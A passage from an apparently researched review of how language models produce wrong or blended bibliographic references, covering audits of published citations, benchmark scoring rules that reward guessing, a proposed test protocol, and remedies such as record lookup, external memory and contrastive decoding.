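| Field | All papers | Popular | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 91.1% | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Venue | 87.6% | 97.4% | 67.0% |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 71.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 41.4% |
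| DOI | 75.5% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| All nine fields | 83.6% | 92.7% | 65.0% |

Author names were the most accurate field in Rao and Callison-Burch's study and the least accurate in Chen and colleagues', mainly because of how Rao and Callison-Burch tested them. Their prompt named the first author, and their program checked only that person's surname, so a model could pass by copying the surname from the prompt. When they required every surname to match, accuracy fell from about 91% to 79.6%.

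They examined the 310 records that failed only the stricter test. In a third of them, the model had found the right paper but cut the author list short. Another 27% differed only in formatting, such as accents, and 17% had extra authors. Only 23% had mostly different names, so a wrong author list usually did not come from another paper.

The prompt supplied the title as well. Most title errors were small differences in wording or formatting, which say little about memory.

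Accuracy dropped by 27.7 percentage points from popular to recent papers, which Rao and Callison-Burch take as evidence that the models rely heavily on parametric memory even when they can search. Some of the drop must have another cause, because GPT-5's accuracy on papers about artificial intelligence fell from 59.7% for 2025 to 34.6% for 2026, although its training ended before either year. The researchers attribute that fall to search engines being slow to index new papers. Gemini's accuracy dropped by only 9.7 points from popular to recent papers, so better search can close most of the gap.

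### Wrong venues, years and pages

The models left out 10.1% of the values and got 3.5% partly right. Another 1.8% had no verifiable source, which Rao and Callison-Burch call fabricated, and 1.0% were substituted from a different work. Whether a value is labeled fabricated or substituted depends on how easily someone can recognize its source, so the nearly twofold difference may not mean that invention is that much more common than substitution.

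Excluding variations in a venue's name, the researchers found 94 wrong venues, most of which followed one of three patterns. In one, models gave a sibling journal from the same publisher, such as *JCO Oncology Practice* for the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*. In another, they gave a different journal in the same subfield, such as *Physical Review A* for *Physical Review Letters*. Both patterns replace the correct journal with a closely related one, as the gist hypothesis predicts. But the correct and incorrect names also share most of their words, so confusion between similar wording would explain these errors equally well.

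In the third pattern, the model cited a preprint, an early version posted online, when the paper had appeared at a conference. Some of these citations may not be errors. The researchers intended to accept any real version of a paper, but they found preprints for only 5 of the 247 artificial intelligence papers they first selected, although researchers in that field routinely post them.

If a model gives 2019 for a 2016 paper, we can learn almost nothing about where the wrong year came from, because a huge number of papers were published in 2019. A second model, acting as judge, labeled a value as substituted only if it clearly came from another work. It could label a year that was off by one as partly right, and it had to label other wrong years as fabricated. These definitions explain why it labeled no year as substituted, so that result does not show that models never copy a year from a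 similar paper.

Page numbers have the same problem. Gemini gave pages 539–547 for a paper that appears on pages 548–556 of a conference volume, and the judge called this fabricated. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the model remembered the paper's length but not its position. The wrong range is the right length, but it also ends on the page before the paper begins, so it could belong to the previous paper in the volume. The model could also have copied it from a faulty record of the same paper.

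A person rechecked 158 of the values that the judge had called fabricated and thought that 44 were partly right and 16 were substituted. So the true share of substitutions is probably higher than 1.0%, especially among numbers.

### A withdrawn estimate of 17%

References in published papers have passed through authors and reviewers, who should remove many of the errors. In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 recent surveys of language models did not lead to any source. İlter withdrew that figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), after rechecking the same papers.

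The original program read the references from PDF files. Extracting text from a PDF often removes spaces, so a valid DOI could run into the next word and stop working, and the program counted the result as a hallucinated identifier. The program also failed to extract any references from 16 of the 50 papers.

For the new audit, İlter read the references from the files that the authors used to produce their papers. Only 13 of 9,012 checkable references (0.14%) were fabricated, and 11 of those were in two papers. None of the 13 was among the 939 references that the first program had flagged. At least 652 of the 939 were real works, and 208 matched nothing in the authors' files and were probably fragments of tables and captions.

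### Chimeric references

Nine of the 13 fabrications were what İlter calls chimeric references, whose parts are plausible and partly real but together describe no existing publication. One cites a paper on REPE, a method that helps software understand spoken requests in several languages.

| Field | Reference in the survey | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling" | "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners", with a subtitle on aligning representations and predictions |
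| Authors | Zhang, Chen and Zhao | Zhu, Cheng, Chen, Zhuang, Huang and Zou |
| Venue | EMNLP 2024, main proceedings | ACL 2024, short papers |
| DOI | A code in the right format for EMNLP | A different code |

Whoever or whatever wrote the reference got the gist of the paper right but not its exact title. The year and acronym are correct, and the description of the method is fair. The real paper addresses a task usually split into intent detection, which means working out what a speaker wants, and slot filling, which means picking out the details.

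The wrong venue is similar to the correct one, since ACL and EMNLP are two of the main conferences on language processing. The wrong authors are harder to explain. Chen appears in both lists, but it is a very common surname, and nobody has traced Zhang or Zhao to a similar paper. So the venue is probably a substitution, and the names and title may be inventions.

Another chimeric reference keeps the name of a real method, ContrastiveMix, but its title is about understanding spoken language. The real paper is about searching for information across languages. Understanding spoken language is the subject of the REPE paper, so this error looks more like a mix-up between neighboring papers.

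A third reference gets two first names wrong. It credits a paper to Schramowski, Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen, but the real authors include Schramowski, Cigdem Turan and Nico Andersen. Comparing only surnames would not reveal either error.

Chimeric references are hard to detect because each check relies on a part that may be real. İlter first searched for the titles. Five of the nine had changed so much that the search did not find the real paper, so there was no author list to compare. Two others looked like real papers with slightly different titles. Comparing authors flagged only the remaining two. Checking identifiers could also mislead, because two of the nine references carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted.

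In the audit, İlter judged the doubtful references with help from an AI system, and no second person checked the verdicts independently. It is also unclear from the references who or what produced them. Generic pairs of authors such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa" and repeated invented names suggest a language model, but a person working from memory, or software that imports faulty records, could produce some of the same errors.

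### Audits of conference papers

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined 113,588 references in computing education papers from 2021 to early 2026. They identified 464 suspicious references and confirmed that 30 of them, in 14 papers, were hallucinated. All 14 papers appeared in 2025 or 2026, which the spread of language models explains better than ordinary carelessness does. Most of the suspicious references had innocent explanations, such as a damaged database record or an omitted author.

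Thirteen of the 30 hallucinated references matched no real paper. The other 17 had a real title but at least some invented authors, and seven of these also named at least one correct author.

All 17 references had wrong authors, but this is weak evidence about which field is wrong most often. When a reference's title matched a paper in the database, Denny and colleagues examined it further only if the authors did not match. They would usually have missed a reference with the right title and authors but the wrong year.

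One of the 17 closely resembles the Kaplan error. It has the title, venue and DOI of a real 2023 paper, "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", but lists David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox as the authors. All three are prominent researchers in computing education, but none of them wrote the paper. As with Kaplan, either gist or popularity could explain the mistake.

The share of references that auditors call wholly invented depends on how they look for a real paper behind each one. Denny and colleagues counted a reference as partly real if its title was real, so they would probably have classed the REPE reference as invented. Rao and Callison-Burch cite an analysis of 100 hallucinated references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, which classed 66% as total fabrications. In İlter's audit, only four of 13 had no recognizable source.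 These figures can't be compared without knowing how hard each auditor searched.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences and their workshops. They found at least one hallucinated reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). They treated a reference as a candidate only if its title had no close match in their databases, so they would have missed most references with a real title but wrong authors.

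One of their examples credits Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black with a nonexistent 2022 paper on AI for language learning. The model invented the title but substituted a link to a real paper, which is about a language model called Canine.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates the number of hallucinated references statistically, without judging each one. It treats the share of unmatched references from before language models came into use as the normal level of error, and attributes the later excess to hallucination. Denny and colleagues report its estimate for 2025 as 146,932 nonexistent references. The method allows for a constant rate of matching errors like those that misled İlter, but not for a rate that changes over time. It also can't distinguish invented references from blended ones.

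### Do invented references recur?

Different models sometimes invented the same package names, but none of these audits systematically searched for hallucinated references that recur in the same way. Sakai and colleagues could not have counted them, because they stopped checking a paper once they found one hallucinated reference.

Sakai and colleagues did find one invented reference that recurs, a supposed ACL 2024 paper by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang on attacks that distract a language model. The paper doesn't exist, but Google Scholar lists it and at least two papers cite it. The simplest explanation is copying, since once an invented reference appears in a search engine, other authors can import it without using a language model. Sakai and colleagues also describe a real paper whose wrong identifier has spread to hundreds of later references.

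İlter found that, within a single survey, two invented co-authors of a paper on a test called CodeMixBench reappear as authors of another paper that seems not to exist. This suggests that the two references have a common origin, but it doesn't suggest that another model would produce the same names.

Naser's data are the closest to a direct test. Titles that only one model produced matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that three or more models produced. When a model answered the same prompt three times, the titles it produced only once were real 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it produced at least twice.

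So invented titles seem to recur much less than invented package names, many of which came back in all ten attempts. Titles have many more words that can vary, so even a stable idea for a paper could lead to a different title each time. Naser counted repeated titles, which doesn't measure how often models repeat a mistake about a real title. If three models all credited Tay's paper to Kaplan, their answers would add to the evidence that the title is real, even though the author is wrong.

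### Whole records or separate fields?

A model could produce a wrong reference by giving the complete record of a different paper or by getting individual fields wrong. Most of these studies can detect only the second kind of error. When someone asks a model for papers on a topic, the complete record of any relevant paper is a correct answer. The audits of published articles checked only whether each cited work exists, so they would miss a real paper cited in place of another, even if it didn't support the claim beside it.

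Rao and Callison-Burch could detect both because they asked for particular papers. They found that the fields that identify a paper tend to be wrong together. When the year was wrong, the venue was also wrong 87% of the time, and when the venue was wrong, the DOI was wrong 98% of the time. They interpret this as a sign that the model had found a different paper.

Their own count gives that explanation little support. Only 14 of the 1,372 records with an error had three or more substituted fields, which is how they define a whole-record substitution. Another 895 had one or two errors, and 463 had several errors of mixed kinds. About three-fifths of the faulty values were missing, so several fields could often be wrong together because the model had found too little information.

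The 14 cases are probably an undercount. In one, the researchers asked GPT-5 for a 2016 paper by Yamashita about relapses after surgery for a urinary tract cancer. GPT-5 returned another 2016 paper by Yamashita, about recurrence after the same operation. The judge labeled the title, venue and DOI as substituted but called the volume, issue and pages fabricated, although they fitted the substituted journal. If GPT-5 had copied the title from the prompt and taken the rest from the wrong paper, the judge would have found only two substitutions, and the record would not have counted.

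Another test for whole-record errors is how strongly mistakes cluster. If each field failed independently at its average rate, about half of the records for popular papers would be entirely correct. The actual share was about 64%, so errors on popular papers are fairly scattered. For recent papers, independent errors would leave no more than about 3% of records entirely correct, but about 30% were. With an unfamiliar paper, a model seems either to produce a good record or to get much of it wrong.

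Errors in separate fields therefore fit the evidence better than substitution of whole records, at least for papers that a model has learned something about. Whole records are sometimes substituted, and 11 of the 14 cases involved medicine or little-cited papers, where exact memory should be weak. But "blend" is still too strong a word for many of the other errors. The wrong venue is often that of a recognizably similar paper, but none of these studies measured how many of the wrong authors had written a similar paper.

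## What factuality tests should measure

Factuality tests consist of questions with known answers. Most of them would miss substitutions too, because they mark each answer only as right or wrong. Two models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly would both score 60%, even if one named authors from similar papers for the remaining 40 and the second answered "I don't know" to them.

In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave answers that matched the subject of the question 38.8% of the time. But Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer about 31% of the time and Gemma only about 3%.

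Counting abstentions separates omissions from false statements but still groups blends with inventions. That difference matters if, as seems likely, blends are harder for readers to notice. Someone who looks up *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* will find a real paper and may not check who wrote it, whereas a search for an invented title finds nothing.

We know of no experiment that has compared how often readers notice each kind of error. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzed 100 hallucinated references in NeurIPS 2025 papers and classed 66 as total fabrications and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Reviewers therefore miss total fabrications as well as mixtures. Nobody knows how many of each kind they caught, so we can't tell from these numbers which is harder to notice.

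### Why common scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. The correct answer is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", from Carnegie Mellon University in 2001.

| Model | Title given | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
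| DeepSeek-R1 | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT | 2007 |

All three answers would score zero, although GPT-4o's was much closer. It had the right university, a year that was off by one, and a title about online methods in machine learning, which looks like good gist memory without the exact title. A score of zero also does not show whether the wrong titles were invented or belong to other people's dissertations.

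"I don't know" would also score zero, which is central to Kalai and colleagues' argument. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining however unlikely the guess is to be right. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favoring models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave to a fair answer containing a hallucination.

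They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. To make a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, a wrong answer should cost t ÷ (1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how scoring models by accuracy can discourage a useful change. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but it also cut wrong answers from 44% to 14%. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

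When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the researchers changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

Comparing two answers removes errors that vary between attempts, such as the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, but not a substitution such as "Kaplan" if a model gives it every time. The remaining 14% may therefore contain a larger share of substitutions than the original 44%, but neither accuracy nor a penalty would show this.

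### How current tests score wrong answers

Some recent tests still treat abstaining as failure. *Composition Collapse* (2026) marks abstaining as incorrect when the question is about a real fact from the model's training period. Other tests use SimpleQA's three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) adds a fourth for unclear cases and reports how often models abstain, but its main measure is accuracy. On its test without search, o3 scored higher than GPT-5 (57.0% to 55.7%), although about 41% of o3's answers were wrong, compared with about 31% of GPT-5's.

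Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, use the F1 score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over the questions attempted. It simplifies to

F1 = 2 × share correct ÷ (1 + share attempted).

By this formula, one more guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. The best model tested scored 55.6%, so guessing would lower its expected score only when it was less than 28% sure of the answer.

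*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tells models that abstaining is better than being wrong, and subtracts one point for each wrong answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that search a collection of documents, subtracts four, so answering raises the expected score only above 80% confidence. It does not tell the systems about the penalty, because it aims to measure how they normally behave.

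The choice of scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. In this invented example, model A answers all 100 questions and gets 50 right, while model B answers 60, gets 45 right and declines the other 40.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50 | 45 |
| F1 | 50 | 56 |
| Minus one point per wrong answer | 0 | 30 |
| Minus four points per wrong answer | −150 | −15 |

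When Jackson and colleagues published their test, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. Scores have since risen a great deal. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly, so when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time.

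Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. A single score can hide that difference, so it helps to report knowledge and abstention separately, as *Jais 3* (2026) does for a family of Arabic-centric models. Artificial Analysis also reports both. Its overall index of model ability gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%, according to the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka.

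None of these scores depends on what the wrong answer was. *Composition Collapse* lists "wrong entity" among its reasons for rejecting an answer, but marks it the same as an incomplete answer. The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026) also put wrong and incomplete answers in one category. *HAD* (2025), which trains models to detect hallucinations, does separate confusion between people or time periods from invented names. But its categories do not record which item a wrong value came from, or whether that item was a close neighbor of the right one.

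Recording the source is a proposal, and automated graders could probably do some of it. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested its grader by taking 3,065 true statements and replacing one value in each with the matching value for something else. The grader accepted only 2.2% of the altered statements. The replacements did not have to come from similar items, so the grader might accept values from close neighbors more often.

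People who build general tests also tend to remove the questions most useful for studying blends. The original SimpleQA contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues removed most of them because so many similar questions distort a general test. But with the full set, researchers could check whether a model's wrong date for one municipality was the right date for another.

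### CiteAudit's altered references

Tests for programs that check references pay more attention to individual fields. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mixed 3,586 genuine references with 2,500 false ones made by altering verified references.

| Altered field | Number | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 1,000 | Replace key terms with related ones, paraphrase the title, or write a new one on the same topic |
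| Authors | 1,000 | Add nonexistent people, delete real ones, alter names, or make up the whole list |
| Other details | 500 | Give a related but wrong venue, shift the year, or supply a false identifier |

They also collected 467 naturally occurring false references and 2,889 genuine ones. They argue that the altered references resemble natural errors because GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 72% of both. However, equal detection rates do not prove that the errors are alike, and their results for other models are mixed.

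| Model | Altered references caught | Natural false references caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 72% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 18% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67% | 20% |

The genuine references in the two sets also differ. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 in the first set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the second, so messier formatting in real papers may explain some of the gap in the table.

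The main problem for studying blends is the source of the wrong values. None of the author changes deliberately uses a similar paper's real authors, so the test set has no equivalent of the Kaplan error. The wrong venues and the identifiers that belong to another paper are closer to natural substitutions.

A natural blend can also draw on several neighbors, as GPT-4.1's false reference on RFM analysis did. Shi and colleagues describe a category for errors in several fields, but each of their 2,500 altered references belongs to one of the three categories in the table above.

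In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) create false references and record which field is wrong in each. A language model proposes a false value for one field, and a program keeps the rest of the reference unchanged. Labels like these would help to score predictions of which field a model will get wrong. Li, Lin and Ma also collected 957 naturally occurring false references from papers that two conferences had rejected, which researchers can compare with the artificial ones.

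Swapping a single value can be realistic. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 245 wrong answers that models gave to Japanese questions, and found that many named the wrong thing of the right type, such as another former prime minister instead of Shinzo Abe. A better set of altered references would take each wrong value from an identified similar paper, and sometimes combine values from two or three. This proposed set would measure only whether a checker catches blends, not how often models produce them.

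### A protocol for testing forecasts

A forecast needs a list of expected wrong answers written in advance. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) does something similar by planting a false name in a passage and checking whether the model repeats it. But there the prompt supplies the wrong answer, whereas someone making a value forecast has to find it in the training data.

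The protocol below is a proposal. Some of its steps rest on evidence, and others are untested.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose pairs of facts that appear equally often in the training text, one with many similar facts nearby (dense) and one with few (sparse). | Evidence: models do worse on rare facts, so an unmatched comparison would confuse crowding with rarity. |
| 2. For each fact, list five close neighbors, five famous values of the same type and five random values of that type. Remove any correct answers. | Proposal |
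| 3. Fix the lists, then ask each question in about ten wordings, without answer options, and allow the model to say that it does not know. | Evidence: options supply candidates, and Kim and colleagues found that about ten rephrasings gave stable labels. |
| 4. Record the most frequent wrong answer to each question and count how many of these are on each list. | Proposal |

Suppose a model gives 200 wrong answers. The neighbor list contains 90 of them (45%), the popularity list 70 (35%) and the random list 10 (5%). The first two lists contain far more than the third, so the wrong answers are not spread evenly across all values of the right type.

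The gap of 20 between neighbors and popularity is harder to interpret, because some answers may be on both lists. McNemar's test, a standard check for such comparisons, uses only the answers that one list caught and the other missed. If 60 answers are on both lists, the neighbor list alone caught 30 and the popularity list alone caught 10. The test statistic is the difference divided by the square root of the total:

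(30 − 10) ÷ √(30 + 10) = 3.2.

If the lists were equally good, a value above 2 in either direction would arise by chance only about 5% of the time, so this gap is probably real. But if the lists share no answers, the calculation is (90 − 70) ÷ √(90 + 70) = 1.6, and the same gap of 20 could easily be luck.

The test also assumes that the answers are independent. If the model answers "Kaplan" to 20 questions about scaling, those 20 matches are closer to one finding than to 20. Researchers should report how many different names the matches include, and repeat the calculation without the most common name.

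A gap that passed these checks would show that a fact's neighborhood predicts specific wrong answers better than overall fame does, but not that gist causes the errors, because neighbors may also share wording or appear in the same documents. Testing whether gist is the cause would require separate neighbor lists based on meaning, wording and co-occurrence.

The result also wouldn't show that all 90 matches came from confusion with a neighbor. If 60 of them are also on the popularity list, fame explains those 60 equally well. That overlap would also mean that another 100 wrong answers are on neither list, and these could be inventions or neighbors that ranked sixth or lower. A match requires only that the answer be one of five names, which is an easier test than predicting the exact name.

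The neighbor list might also do well only because it contains people who are famous within the field. As with the films, researchers could check this with a fourth list, taken from the neighbors of a different paper in the same field and matched for fame. If that list also contained about 90 of the answers, using the fact's own neighbors would not have improved the predictions.

Comparing dense and sparse facts tests a separate prediction, that errors are more frequent when there are similar facts nearby. If the researchers asked equal numbers of both kinds and 120 of the 200 wrong answers came from dense facts, that would support the prediction. They should be careful when comparing how many errors the neighbor list catches in each group, because five names cover much less of a dense neighborhood. The list could catch a smaller share of errors there even if substitutions were more common.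 Repeating the count with longer lists would help.

### Closed data, different versions and search

Researchers can build proper neighbor lists only for models with public training text, such as OLMo, so those models are the best ones to start with. For closed models, they need a stand-in for the training text, such as Wikipedia. *The FACTS Leaderboard* requires every answer in its test without search to appear in Wikipedia, on the assumption that all developers train on it. If a neighbor list based on Wikipedia predicts a closed model's errors, that would still be evidence for the hypothesis, but if it doesn't, either the hypothesis is wrong or Wikipedia is too different from the real training text.

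Researchers should also keep the lists private until they have finished testing. A public list that links Tay's paper with Kaplan could enter the training text of later models and teach them the error. This is only a precaution, since Artificial Analysis found an average difference of just 0.2 points between its public and private questions across 86 models.

A factuality test needs rules, set in advance, for papers with several versions. Shi and colleagues' checker allows a difference of up to two years between a preprint and the published paper. It also accepts shortened author lists, although their test set counts a deleted author as an error. A clearer approach would be to list every real version of each paper and accept a record that matches any one of them. An answer that combines the preprint's year with the journal's name should have its own category, because it mixes two versions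 of one paper rather than two different papers. Li and colleagues' test has a similar middle category for doubtful cases such as nicknames.

A test of parametric memory has to turn search off, as *AA-Omniscience* and *SimpleQA Verified* do, because with search on, a wrong name might come from a page the model has just read. *The FACTS Leaderboard* tests models with and without search, but uses different questions for each. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.5% without search and 73.2% with it, but we can't tell how much of that difference comes from search and how much from the questions.

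It would be better to ask the same questions with search on and off, and to save every page the model reads. If a wrong name appears on one of those pages, the model may have copied it. If the name appears on none of them, and the model gave the same name with search off, the error probably came from parametric memory.

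## Which remedies reduce blends

If blends happen because an exact detail is weak and a neighboring fact is strong, a remedy could supply the detail or weaken the neighboring fact. Other remedies flag the answer as doubtful without changing it.

Each remedy also tests what caused the error. Giving a model the right author corrects an invented name as easily as one taken from a neighboring paper, so success with this remedy is little evidence of the cause. If the right author appears once the neighboring paper's influence is reduced, the model's weights must already have contained the name.

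### Copying from official records

After their audit of BibTeX records, Rao and Callison-Burch tested clibib, a program of about 230 lines that takes an identifier, such as a DOI, and fetches the matching record from a server that draws on publishers' and libraries' databases. No language model writes any part of that record. The model can then use the exact record to reject a plausible wrong answer, a process similar to recollection rejection in people.

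The study tested two arrangements. In the single-stage version, the model searched the web for the paper, sent an identifier to clibib and wrote the final record, all in one task. In the two-stage version, the model first wrote its record as before. A program then fetched the official record, and the model compared the two field by field without search tools.

| | Single-stage (GPT-5 and Claude) | Two-stage (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini) |
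|---|---|---|
| Correct fields before | 80.9% | 83.6% |
| Correct fields after | 85.3% | 91.5% |
| Errors corrected | 43.4% | 52.3% |
| Correct fields made wrong | 4.8% | 0.8% |

The two-stage version also raised the share of error-free records from 50.9% to 78.3%. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the gain to having the model search and revise in separate steps instead of at once.

The two-stage version also took the paper's identifier from the researchers' own data, so it started with the right one, whereas in the single-stage version the model had to find it. GPT-5 corrected 15.1% of its substituted values in the single-stage version and 57.1% in the two-stage version, a bigger improvement than for any other type of error. Some of that improvement probably came from starting with the right identifier, which a real user might not be able to provide.

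Looking up a reference doesn't help if the model retrieves the wrong record. If it searches for Tay's paper, finds Kaplan's and sends that DOI to clibib, it gets back a correct record of Kaplan's paper. A blend is easier to fix if it keeps Tay's title, because a search for that title should return Tay and the nine co-authors. A search for a rewritten title may find nothing.

The single-stage results fit this explanation. The models corrected 49.2% of missing values and 47.5% of partly right ones, but only 18.1% of fabricated values and 14.9% of substituted ones (28 of 188). Of the 1,277 corrections, 924 filled in a blank. Accuracy rose by 19.1 percentage points for issue numbers, but by only 0.4 for authors and 0.1 for venues.

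Even the two-stage version fully corrected only 2 of the 14 records in which the model had substituted most of another paper's details. Rao and Callison-Burch point to gaps in the databases as a reason. Their instructions may also have contributed. They told the model to keep its own record whenever its title differed from the one the lookup returned, on the assumption that the lookup had found the wrong paper. If the model's record was the wrong one, following this rule would leave the error in place.

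The researchers had used the same server to build much of their answer key, which could have inflated the gains. When they repeated the analysis on the 694 papers from fields where they had a second database, the gain was slightly larger, at 9.8 points. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the second database covered only some of those papers.

### Keeping facts outside the weights

Another approach is to train the model to look facts up instead of memorizing them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained small models on Wikipedia text in which another model had marked the facts. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, the date goes into a database under his name and the relation "birth date". The model learns to write a query where the date would appear, and the system inserts the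 date from the database. Training does not penalize the model for failing to predict the date, so it does little to make the model memorize it.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written query with the model's internal activity, a list of numbers. When the model reaches a fact, the system compares the list at that point with those stored for about 240 million facts and inserts the fact whose list is closest. The table compares models with 360 million parameters, all trained on the same Wikipedia text.

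| Test | Standard model | With lookup | Same model, lookup disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (questions on obscure subjects) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| SimpleQA Verified (hard factual questions) | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx (completing a statement) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore (accuracy of biographies) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Disabling the lookup removed most or all of the gain on every test, so most of the improvement came from the database.

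The system can still fetch the wrong fact from an exact database because it finds facts by similarity. A question about one person could return a similar person's birthplace. Feldman and colleagues report that most PopQA errors in a version trained on more web text came from fetching the wrong fact. Fewer came from failing to look one up, and the model rarely misused a fact it had fetched. Mix-ups could therefore happen in the lookup instead of the weights, and Barman and colleagues' argument about lures among embeddings may apply there. Zhao and colleagues also list inexact matching as a source of errors. But these errors are easy to trace because the system shows which fact it used.

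A separate database also makes corrections safer. Changing or deleting one entry doesn't affect the other entries, whereas Zucchet and colleagues found that training a model on new people damaged its knowledge of others. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the entries for a small share of the facts about invented authors, the model lost those facts and kept its general abilities.

The external memory in *MLP Memory* (2025) is a separate network trained to imitate a system that searches the training text. Like the language model, it stores knowledge in shared weights rather than exact records, so similar facts could interfere there too. *KARLA* (2026) instead draws on a database the user already has, which suits an organization with its own reliable records.

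Zhao's and Feldman's groups both trained models with fewer than 400 million parameters. Their results show that lookup helps models that can memorize little, but the benefit may be smaller for a commercial model that already knows many of the same facts.

### Subtracting the neighbor's influence

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the law of overshadowing, also designed a method to counteract it. They call it CoDA, and it changes how the model chooses its answer without any further training:

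1. Run the full question and keep every candidate for the next token that is at least 1% as likely as the top one.
2. Hide one token of the question and run it again. Repeat this with other tokens to find one that the model seems to be ignoring, because hiding it changes the probabilities very little.
3. Give each candidate a new score:

   score = log p(candidate | full question) − log p(candidate | question with the token hidden).

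4. Choose the candidate with the highest score.

If a candidate passes the 1% test only with the full question, it has no comparable second probability, so CoDA subtracts the lowest value among the candidates that became more likely when the token was hidden.

Suppose the question is who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, and CoDA hides "Architectures". These probabilities are invented.

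| Name | Full question | "Architectures" hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 60% | 80% | −0.29 |
| Tay | 25% | 5% | 1.61 |

Kaplan is the more likely answer before the subtraction, but mostly because of the words that remain when "Architectures" is hidden. Tay depends more on the hidden word, so Tay wins after the subtraction. The subtraction can also promote a bad answer. A researcher whose probability fell from 6% to 0.9% when the word was hidden would score 1.90 and beat Tay, despite being an unlikely answer to the full question.

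Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on two models from 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers without and with CoDA.

| Task | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Overshadowed times of events | 41.4 → 65.0 | 39.5 → 61.2 |
| Overshadowed random tokens | 20.8 → 46.8 | 21.6 → 49.5 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 → 26.8 | 12.6 → 27.7 |
| MemoTrap proverbs | 28.8 → 41.9 | 31.3 → 42.5 |

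The gains in the first two rows are good evidence for interference. CoDA adds no facts, so the models must already have contained some information about the rare answers they failed to give.

The other two rows are less relevant to blends. NQ-Swap replaces the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and MemoTrap asks for a proverb with an unusual ending. In both, the model scores by following the prompt rather than what it learned in training, so the results provide little evidence about how well it recalls a weakly stored fact.

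CoDA made much less difference on ordinary questions. Llama-2-7B's score rose from 56.0 to 56.3 on TriviaQA and from 22.1 to 24.3 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. It fell by 1.8 points on a common-sense test and by 1.5 on a broad knowledge exam. Overshadowing may cause few of the errors on ordinary questions, or hiding a single token may be too crude a way to isolate it. Zhang and colleagues also found that CoDA struggles more to recover rare facts as the popular ones become more dominant.

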